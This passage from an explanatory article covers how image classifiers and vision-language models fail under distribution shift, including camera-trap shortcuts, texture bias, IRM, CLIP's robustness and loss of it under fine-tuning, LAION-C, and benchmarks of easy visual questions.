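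Training reinforces that rule because relying on the rock lowers the loss, just as relying on the coyote's muzzle does. The rock may well be the easier cue, since it looks much the same in every frame, while the animal may be small, blurred or half hidden by a bush.

A model can also combine both kinds of evidence. Suppose a blurred animal is standing in front of the rock. The animal's shape favours bobcat by 4 to 1, and the background favours coyote by 9 to 1. If the two cues are otherwise independent, the combined odds are 9 to 4 for coyote, or 69%. "Coyote" is therefore the best answer at this camera, and choosing it in such cases will improve the model's score on held-out pictures from the same camera.

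An ecologist then puts up a third camera, also facing pale rock, in a place where bobcats and coyotes are equally common. The background no longer indicates the species, and the same blurred shape is a bobcat 80% of the time. The model still labels it a coyote because its parameters reflect the old odds.

Cropping removes most of the background, so it gives a rough check on whether real models behave like this. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) repeated the comparison on data from the 20 cameras. At new locations, accuracy dropped by roughly 30% with whole pictures and by about 15% with crops. That fits the explanation, but the remaining drop is large. A crop still includes some background, and a new camera may also differ in angle, lighting and flash type (infrared or white).

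### Shortcuts, and the cat with elephant skin

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review led by Robert Geirhos, explains such failures in general terms. Many rules can fit a training set. Some, such as memorising the pictures, fail on held-out data. Others rely on a shortcut, as the roadside detector relied on a video-game texture, and these work on held-out data but fail once conditions change. Only the intended rule works both on held-out data and under new conditions.

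The review illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, they found that the network had learned to tell them apart by position.

Texture is a less obvious case, because it belongs to the object itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) compared the influence of texture and shape by using an image generator to repaint one picture with the surface of another. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. When shown a cat repainted with that skin, it still ranked "Indian elephant" first, at 63.9%, and its top three answers included no kind of cat. Across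 many such pictures, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%.

The networks' preference for texture came largely from the training data. The researchers repainted ImageNet's training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue but left shapes intact. The same kind of network, trained on those pictures, chose shape about 81% of the time. These experiments show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but they don't measure how often texture causes mistakes in ordinary photographs. For some animals, a naturalist would also look at texture, such as the spots on a bobcat's coat.

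### Training for features that hold at every site

Repainting works when developers know which cue to remove. Domain generalisation methods try to find the unreliable cues automatically. They train a model on pictures from several sites, each tagged with its site, and look for features that predict the label in the same way at every site. They use no pictures from the site where the model will be used.

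The best-known example is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It divides a model into a part Φ that turns a picture into features and a final classifier w that turns the features into an answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) formulates IRM as finding the Φ and w that minimise the sum of Rᵉ, the average loss at training site e, over all training sites. The classifier w must also be the best possible one for those features at each site separately.

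Suppose 90% of the animals photographed in snow at one camera are bobcats, and 60% at another. A model that uses snow as a feature needs different odds at the two cameras, so no single w is best at both. If tufted ears indicate a bobcat with the same odds at each, IRM should keep the ears and drop the snow. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the working version adds a penalty:

total = sum over sites of [Rᵉ + λ × (slope of Rᵉ with respect to w)²]

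The slope is zero when no small change to w would lower the loss at that site. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement between sites.

IRM worked on a dataset its inventors built for it. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time at one training "site" and 90% at the other, but only 10% in the test. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so no model that ignored colour could exceed 75% accuracy. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test and IRM about 67%. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training sites.

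In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) doubted that progress on such methods was real, because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, from seven datasets, including one drawn from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. When they ran nine algorithms on it and tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods, ordinary training matched or beat the others overall.

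Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS, where they compared ordinary training with IRM, CORAL and Group DRO. CORAL penalises differences between sites in the averages and correlations of the features. Group DRO concentrates training on the site or group with the highest loss.

| WILDS task | Ordinary training | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras, macro F1 | 31.0% | 32.8% | 23.9% | 15.1% |
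| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 64.2% |
| Land use in later satellite images, accuracy in worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Toxic online comments, accuracy for worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 66.3% |

CORAL's small lead on animals is within the variation between training runs. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM scored very low because the estimate of its penalty is biased when a site has few pictures. IRM also assumes that one final classifier can be best at every site, which may not hold for camera traps. If bobcats are half the animals at one camera and a tenth at another, the same blurred outline is more likely to be a bobcat at the first camera. There may then be no final classifier that is best at both, even for a feature of the animal itself.

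One objection that defenders of these methods can raise is that the tests chose the final model unfairly. Developers usually pick the settings that score best on held-out pictures from the training sites, but those pictures contain the same shortcuts as the training set. On the coloured digits, a model that relies on colour scores about 85% on such pictures, while one that ignores colour scores 75% at most, so the developer would discard the model that ignores colour, even though it is the better one. *PGrad* (2023), which follows the DomainBed protocol, acknowledges that this choice is hard without data from the test distribution.

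The benchmarks may matter too. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six domains each, which is little variety from which to learn what stays constant. The comment task in WILDS, where the poor results come from an identifiable minority of the data, shows a clear gain for Group DRO. (Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM there to their showing the minority more often in training.)

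The reply has some merit, but the camera-trap results count against it. WILDS supplied more than 200 training cameras, and Koh and colleagues chose settings on a separate group of unseen cameras, where shortcuts learned from the training cameras should not have helped. IRM still scored half as high as ordinary training. On the tumour task, the same kind of tuning selected the weakest available penalty for both CORAL and IRM. On model selection, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete if it does not specify how to choose the final model, since a developer at a new site has no labelled pictures to choose with.

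### Wildlife models in 2026

Current models start from networks trained on far larger collections, and some now do well at new sites. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted DeepFaune, an open European wildlife classifier, to 28 British classes. He compared the adapted model with the original and with SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier, on pictures from a British citizen-science project. It was hard to guarantee that the test sites were unseen, because 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate pictures were exact copies of pictures in his training archive. The strictest test therefore used 1,850 pictures from the 26 contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the archive.

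If "squirrel" counts as a correct answer for a grey squirrel, the adapted model got 90.5% right, the original DeepFaune 89.9% and SpeciesNet 79.1%. If only the exact species counts, the adapted model scored 90.3%, DeepFaune 51.5% and SpeciesNet 61.6%. Local training mostly taught the model the names that British users need, with no clear gain in recognising the animals. An older study that Fergus cites, on Canadian parks, found that accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones, although its species and pictures were different.

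His results repeat two of the older findings. On the larger test set of 20,212 pictures, a model trained on a tenth of the local data did as well as one trained on all of it (88.7% against 87.9%). A change of site also still produced odd mistakes. The adapted model called 407 roe deer fallow deer, a species absent from the test pictures, and reported an animal in 30% of the empty frames. Its detector mistook patches of background for animals, and its classifier had no label for empty frames. Starting from a newer version of DeepFaune cut the fallow deer errors to 126 but did not reduce the false detections.

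Moving a model to another continent is harder. *WildIng* (2026) reports that a model trained on pictures from the Serengeti was about 16% accurate on pictures from the American camera traps in Beery and colleagues' study. Adding text descriptions to the visual features improved its accuracy.

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognizing living things, at 546 cameras. The model received a list of the species to expect at each camera but no training on that camera's pictures. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

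Further training on labelled pictures from the camera itself initially reduced accuracy. On 20 cameras, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. The two most common species make up about 71% of a camera's pictures on average, so a model can lower its loss by favouring them. The mix of species then changes with the seasons, which causes distribution shift even though the camera stays in place. Training only a small set of added weights, with a loss that corrects for how common each species is, raised average accuracy to 82.2%, though a few cameras still did worse than with no further training.

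Ecologists would like to know whether a model will work at a new camera before they label any pictures. Jeon, Tian and colleagues tested whether the model's average confidence could predict this, but found only a moderate correlation with accuracy, with many cameras far off the trend. In practice, people still check the model's identifications. According to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*, the Idaho Department of Fish and Game uses SpeciesNet for a first pass over pictures from hundreds of cameras and leaves the final identification to its staff.

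## CLIP and training on web-scale image collections

Methods that look for features common to every training site have brought little benefit. Another approach is to collect more varied training pictures. A model trained on photographs, drawings and toys of bananas is less likely to rely on a feature that only the photographs share. Labelling varied pictures by hand is expensive. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of its model of the same name, labelling the 14 million pictures in the full ImageNet collection took more than 25,000 workers. The web has far more pictures that already have captions, and CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) learned from 400 million of them.

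### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together by repeating four steps:

1. Take a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions.
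2. Compute a vector for every picture and every caption.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of each picture to each caption. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Adjust both networks so that each picture moves closer to its own caption and away from the other 32,767.

The loss treats step 4 as a multiple-choice question. If a picture has similarities s₁ to s_N to the N captions in the batch, the model's probability that caption j belongs to it is

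p(j) = exp(sⱼ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)]

The loss for a picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives its true caption. The loss for a caption is calculated the same way, from the probability of its true picture. The number τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose a batch has only three captions, τ is 0.1, and a picture's similarities are 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others. The model then gives the true caption a probability of 67%. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5, the probability rises to 94% and the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.07.

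Researchers call this contrastive training, because the model learns by contrasting true pairs with false ones. OpenAI had first tried training a network to write the captions, but matching captions to images was 4 to 10 times as efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet.

The trained model can sort pictures into classes without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the text encoder turns each text into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector too, and the model picks the class whose text vector is most similar to it. To change the classes, the developer only has to change the texts.

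### Results at equal ImageNet accuracy

The best CLIP model got 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures right without using any of its labelled training pictures. ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on those pictures, also scores 76.2%, so any difference between the two on shifted pictures can't come from a difference in ordinary accuracy. Radford and colleagues compared them on five other test sets:

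| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same recipe) | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles, on varied backgrounds) | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

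Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating ordinary models' accuracy on the original ImageNet set to their accuracy on ImageNetV2. For a model with 76.2% accuracy on the original set, the line predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it. The best-known earlier exception to this trend, also trained on a larger collection, exceeded its predicted accuracy by about one point.

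The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same design, so its score of 2.7% reflects this selection. The differences on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet don't have this problem, and they are still far larger than any gain from the augmentation methods of the previous years.

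CLIP was much weaker on some other tasks. OpenAI reports that CLIP correctly classified 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, compared with 99.75% for people, and attributes the result to poor generalisation to images that the training set didn't cover. CLIP did only slightly better than guessing when counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models beat standard ImageNet models on natural shifts like those in the table, but generally not on the rest of its benchmark.

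### Language, variety or familiar pictures

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its scores alone aren't enough to explain why it was robust. It may have been robust because captions carry more information than labels, or because its training pictures were more numerous and varied. Those pictures may also have included so many sketches and paintings from the web that the test pictures were no longer unfamiliar, which would make its robustness less impressive.

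Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the role of language by training two networks on the same 463,622 pictures from ImageNet's training set. They trained one on the pictures with accompanying text, as in CLIP, and the other on the pictures with ordinary labels. For the text, the researchers recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had given the pictures on Flickr. This text was untidy (a rocking chair had the title "Silent Rocker"), but for 94% of the pictures it included the name of the class.

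Both networks followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP, which suggests that language did not make the first network more robust. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's finished model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Their next experiment kept the varied pictures and removed nearly all the language. It used 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures, a collection on which CLIP-style training produces robust models. The researchers first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to match altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled 11% of the pictures by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network on this labelled subset as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar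 effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also tested more than a hundred wordings of the class texts. Some seemed to increase effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate overall. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate under all conditions. The contrastive loss didn't explain the gain either, since networks trained with such losses on ImageNet pictures showed little or no effective robustness. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already found that training on fewer pictures, chosen at random from the same set, lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line.

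The remaining explanation is the choice of pictures. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use a varied collection without paying anyone to label it consistently. The models in these experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's, so some benefit of language might appear only at larger scale. The experiments also show only that the collection is the cause, not which of its properties help.

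Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well mainly because its training pictures resemble the test pictures. OpenAI kept CLIP's training set private, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. A CLIP model got 35% of the sketches right when LAION-400M had nothing similar, and up to 69% when it had a duplicate.

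To test how much these matches mattered, they removed the matching pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was closer. For example, if the ImageNet picture nearest to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted all LAION pictures with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6. The remaining collection was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was. They started with 201 million pictures, half of LAION plus ImageNet, and removed 8.3 million.

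| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| After removal | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary ImageNet model of equal accuracy (predicted) | 68.3% | about 14% |

The close matches therefore account for about 5 of the 36 points by which the original model beat the prediction. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Pictures that resembled none of the test sets also added little. A model trained on the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six common benchmarks was about as good as one trained on twice as many.

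This rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data. After the removal, the collection still contained sketches of many other things, and a model might combine those with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility. They did not try to remove every sketch because it is hard to define one, and it is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a drawing on a mug should count. Later work cites this study and a 2024 follow-up by the same group as evidence that test sets defined by style overlap with LAION and are no longer out of distribution.

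Variety and familiarity are thus hard to separate, because a more varied collection leaves fewer kinds of picture unfamiliar. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone who wants to sort product sketches, but it matters for conditions that people rarely photograph and post, where the web has neither close matches nor related examples.

### How fine-tuning loses the gain

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on data for a particular task. It is the obvious way to use CLIP in a hospital or a factory, where zero-shot accuracy may be too low. Radford and colleagues tried a mild version that kept the image encoder fixed and fitted only a new final classifier to ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate to about three years of progress. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on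 ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Average accuracy over seven shifted sets fell slightly, and CLIP's advantage over ordinary ImageNet models almost disappeared.

OpenAI compares a model trained for a benchmark to a student who has studied only past exam papers. Fine-tuning may also teach the model new shortcuts. Most bananas in ImageNet are presumably yellow, so a classifier can lower its loss by giving more weight to colour, which doesn't help it recognise a black-and-white sketch. The new data contains no sketches to counteract this. Radford and colleagues say they can't be sure that such shortcuts are the cause.

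The loss of robustness is gradual. When fitted to 16 labelled pictures per class, the classifier only matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and was already worse on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues cite a separate study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

If the model before fine-tuning is better on shifted pictures and the model after it is better at the task, a mixture of the two might do well at both. Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging their parameters, a method known as WiSE-FT:

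θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, the default in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.60 becomes 0.40. The result is a single model that takes no longer to run than either original.

When fine-tuning has changed only the final classifier, averaging the two models' parameters is equivalent to averaging their scores. For example, if the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a banana 3 for "banana" and 1 for "pencil", and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 and 2, the averages are 2 and 1.5. If the zero-shot model scores a photograph of a beagle 1.0 for "beagle" and 1.2 for "basset hound", and the fine-tuned model scores it 3.0 and 1.0, the averages are 2.0 and 1.1. The average gives the right label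 both times because the model that is right has a larger margin between its two scores than the model that is wrong.

The method also works when fine-tuning has changed the whole network, which is more surprising because averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. They connect this with earlier work on networks that share part of their training, as these two do. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as better accuracy on shifted data with no loss on the task itself. However, WiSE-FT can only restore what the zero-shot model could already do, so it should help less in fields where CLIP was already weak.

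### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

ImageNet-C was meant to measure how well models handle image corruptions that were missing from their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer does this for models trained on web images, where blur, noise and heavy compression are common. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found examples of each type. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that a model generalises well or just that it was trained on similar corruptions.

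Their replacement uses six distortions that they designed to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small, unrelated picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random blocks sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares and stars.
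- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels of strength. The test merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take it too, and guessing would score about 6%. In a darkened laboratory, 19 students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for high scores and gave 11,400 answers in all. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the same task. The table gives results for three of them, averaged over the five levels:

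| Distortion | ResNet-50 | CLIP (large, fine-tuned) | EVA (giant) | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 49.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 55.4% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 22.4% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
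| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| All six | 19.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The other two models were trained on much larger collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Overall, those two beat even the best people. Two chat-style models from 2024, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), came close to doing so. Each student worked with only two of the six distortions, so "best" here means the best of about six people. Only a few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted pictures.

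The models' lead comes from the shapes, the stickers and the checkerboard, but their results on the shapes and stickers may reflect a shortcut. Even the mildest stickers hide 66% of the object on average, and the strongest hide 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise what is left of the background, such as water around a boat. Another possible reason is that EVA's training included filling in hidden parts of pictures.

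The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, chance alone would make them agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pictures. If they actually agree on 64%, κ is 0.25. Measured values of κ ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, similar to those for older models. A person who checks a model's answers could therefore catch many of its errors, but would find it harder to guess which pictures will cause them.

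Models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but the lower scores are weaker evidence of unfamiliarity than they seem, because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance. Better evidence comes from a statistical comparison of image features, in which LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (a distance of about 70 against 40). The pictures can be recognised despite the low scores. When the researchers trained one large model on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

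The full results also suggest that the size of the training collection alone does not explain robustness. A mid-sized CLIP model trained on LAION scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 36.4% on LAION-C. A model of the same general type, trained on a larger, labelled version of ImageNet, scored 85.5% and 47.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the CLIP model divides pictures into coarser patches, but CLIP's advantage on sketches and renditions did not carry over to these distortions.

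### Pixel-level tasks

In all these tests, the model gives one label per picture. A car or robot often needs segmentation, which labels every pixel, and high accuracy on whole pictures doesn't guarantee accurate pixel labels when the image is damaged. A classifier can combine weak evidence from the whole picture, so it may still recognise a street when most of the detail has gone. Segmentation also has to locate boundaries, such as the one between kerb and road, and noise can destroy the fine detail that marks them.

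*Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built on DINOv3, for segmentation, depth estimation and similar tasks. DINOv3 is a foundation model, which means that developers train it on broad data and reuse it for many tasks. It learned from images without labels or captions. The researchers froze its parameters to preserve what it had learned and trained only small added modules. WiSE-FT serves the same goal by a different method.

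The tasks also conflict, because segmentation depends on local detail while depth estimation favours smooth, consistent surfaces. The network therefore uses some of the added modules for every task and others only for particular ones. Zhuge and colleagues report the best combined results so far on three standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks consist of ordinary, undamaged images, so the scores do not measure how accurate the pixel labels remain under noise or blur.

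## Vision-language models on easy but unusual images

CLIP can only compare a picture with texts that someone supplies. A vision-language model writes its own answer, so the same system can count mugs, read a sign or judge whether a car will fit into a parking space. The best of these models now answer simple questions about pictures correctly almost every time. They still fail on some pictures that people find easy, and it is hard to predict which ones from the models' other abilities.

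### How a picture reaches a language model

A common design joins an image encoder and a language model that developers first trained separately. The encoder, often of the CLIP type, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the patches and the words of the question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Some developers instead train a single network on text and pictures together from an early stage.

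In both designs, much of what the model knows comes from text. As Vo, Dang and colleagues point out in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a language model learns from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 13 stripes. This prior knowledge can outweigh what is in the picture. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | picture) ∝ P(picture | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs. The visual evidence favours "five" over "four" by 20 to 1, but everything the model has read about dogs favours "four" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 1 for "four", or 98%. Training pushes a language model's probabilities in this direction because that lowers the loss, although the model does not do the calculation explicitly. This works for ordinary photographs, where a dog that seems to have five legs usually has a tail in an odd position or another dog behind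 it, but it fails on the rare picture that really is unusual.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

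Five leading models of early 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones. They counted the legs correctly for 2.5% of the five-legged mammals and 1% of the three-legged birds. About 76% of the answers about altered pictures would have been right for the ordinary object, and about 7% were wrong in some other way.

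Poor counting alone would not produce that pattern, and two other experiments support the explanation that the models rely on prior knowledge. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the rest of the picture was prompting the familiar answer. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points. The expectation can also come from the picture itself. When one cell in a grid broke a regular pattern, models often gave the number that the pattern predicted for that cell, even though nobody had published that grid.

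All five models are now several generations old. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports how later models did on a test of 388 basic tasks, such as following a line through crossings. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%.

### An exam of easy questions

In November 2026, Google researchers published a test meant to measure how often the strongest models fail at easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and so hide its lapses on simple things. Their exam has 544 questions, some text-only and some with a picture. In one picture of several coffee mugs, the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, of a neon sign, it has to list the colour of the third letter of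 each word.

The researchers started from failures that people had posted on X and Reddit, and used them to draw up a list of 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions, which had to meet three requirements:

- The question tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The panel, which they used in May and June 2026, consisted of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.
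- Reviewers agreed that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

This produced 321 seed questions. The final exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, each built from a seed, and covers 20 of the skills.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of question variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family at least once in several tries. A stricter score counts a family only if the model is consistently right across repeated tries and across the variants. On that score the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Smaller models did far worse. One solved nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

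One model can have both scores because real errors cluster in certain families. Suppose first that they don't, and that the model answers each of a family's four questions four times, with each answer independently having a 97% chance of being right. All 16 answers will be right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. Now suppose the model never makes a mistake on 86 of 100 families and is right 79% of the time on the other 14. Its single-try score is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.79, which is again 97%. In each of the 14 weak families, it has only about a 2% chance of getting all 16 answers right, so its consistency score is about 86%.

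The five best models' results were close to the second case. A score of 85.8% means that about 19 of the 136 families contained at least one wrong answer, and an overall error rate of about 3% means that roughly a fifth of the answers in those families were wrong. The models therefore usually got even these tasks right, so a single correct answer is little evidence that a model can be left to do such a task unsupervised.

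Every seed had already fooled at least one model, so the error rate on easy questions in general is presumably lower than 3%. If each of the five panel models gets a question right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 64%, so the filter would keep most such questions. If each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 2%. The exam is therefore mostly made up of questions on which models were at least occasionally unreliable in mid-2026. It is also harder for the panel models than for equally good models outside the panel, because the panel's chance errors helped to determine which questions were included. ImageNet-A has the same selection problem in a more extreme form.

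Both scores come from the same questions, so this selection does not explain the gap between them. It does, however, limit what we can conclude about particular skills. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share depends partly on how many visual questions the exam contains and how hard the panel found them. Longer reasoning before answering helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbols, which is better evidence that vision is a distinct weakness. If the image encoder's vectors do not record whether a mug is steaming, reasoning for longer does not give the language model that information.

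### Reading what a scene implies

Scores are much lower when the answer is not directly visible. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and short videos that people can answer at a glance. Examples include whether a car will fit between two parked ones, why a person has stopped running after a bus, and what the hidden label on a beaker must be, given the labels on its neighbours. Models answered in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, accepted an answer only if it met every requirement on a list.

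| | All questions | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 27.2% | 18.9% |

Models are improving quickly on this test, judging by the two versions of Claude Opus, but the best one is still about 40 points behind people. This gap is harder to attribute to the choice of questions than the gap on Google's exam. Reviewers cut 3,466 draft questions to 522 by requiring unanimous human agreement on the answer, and their published rules do not require that a model get the question wrong. But they also removed questions answerable from a close-up of the picture, which eliminated many of the easier ones.

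GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without the pictures and videos, so it was using them. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misread something visible, such as size or the direction a person was facing. In 41% it had failed to infer something that the scene implied, and in only 5% it had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. Giving models tools to manipulate the image narrowed but did not close the gap with people. When at least five models got a question wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so a vote among several models would correct fewer errors than if they failed independently.

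### 133 ways to alter an image

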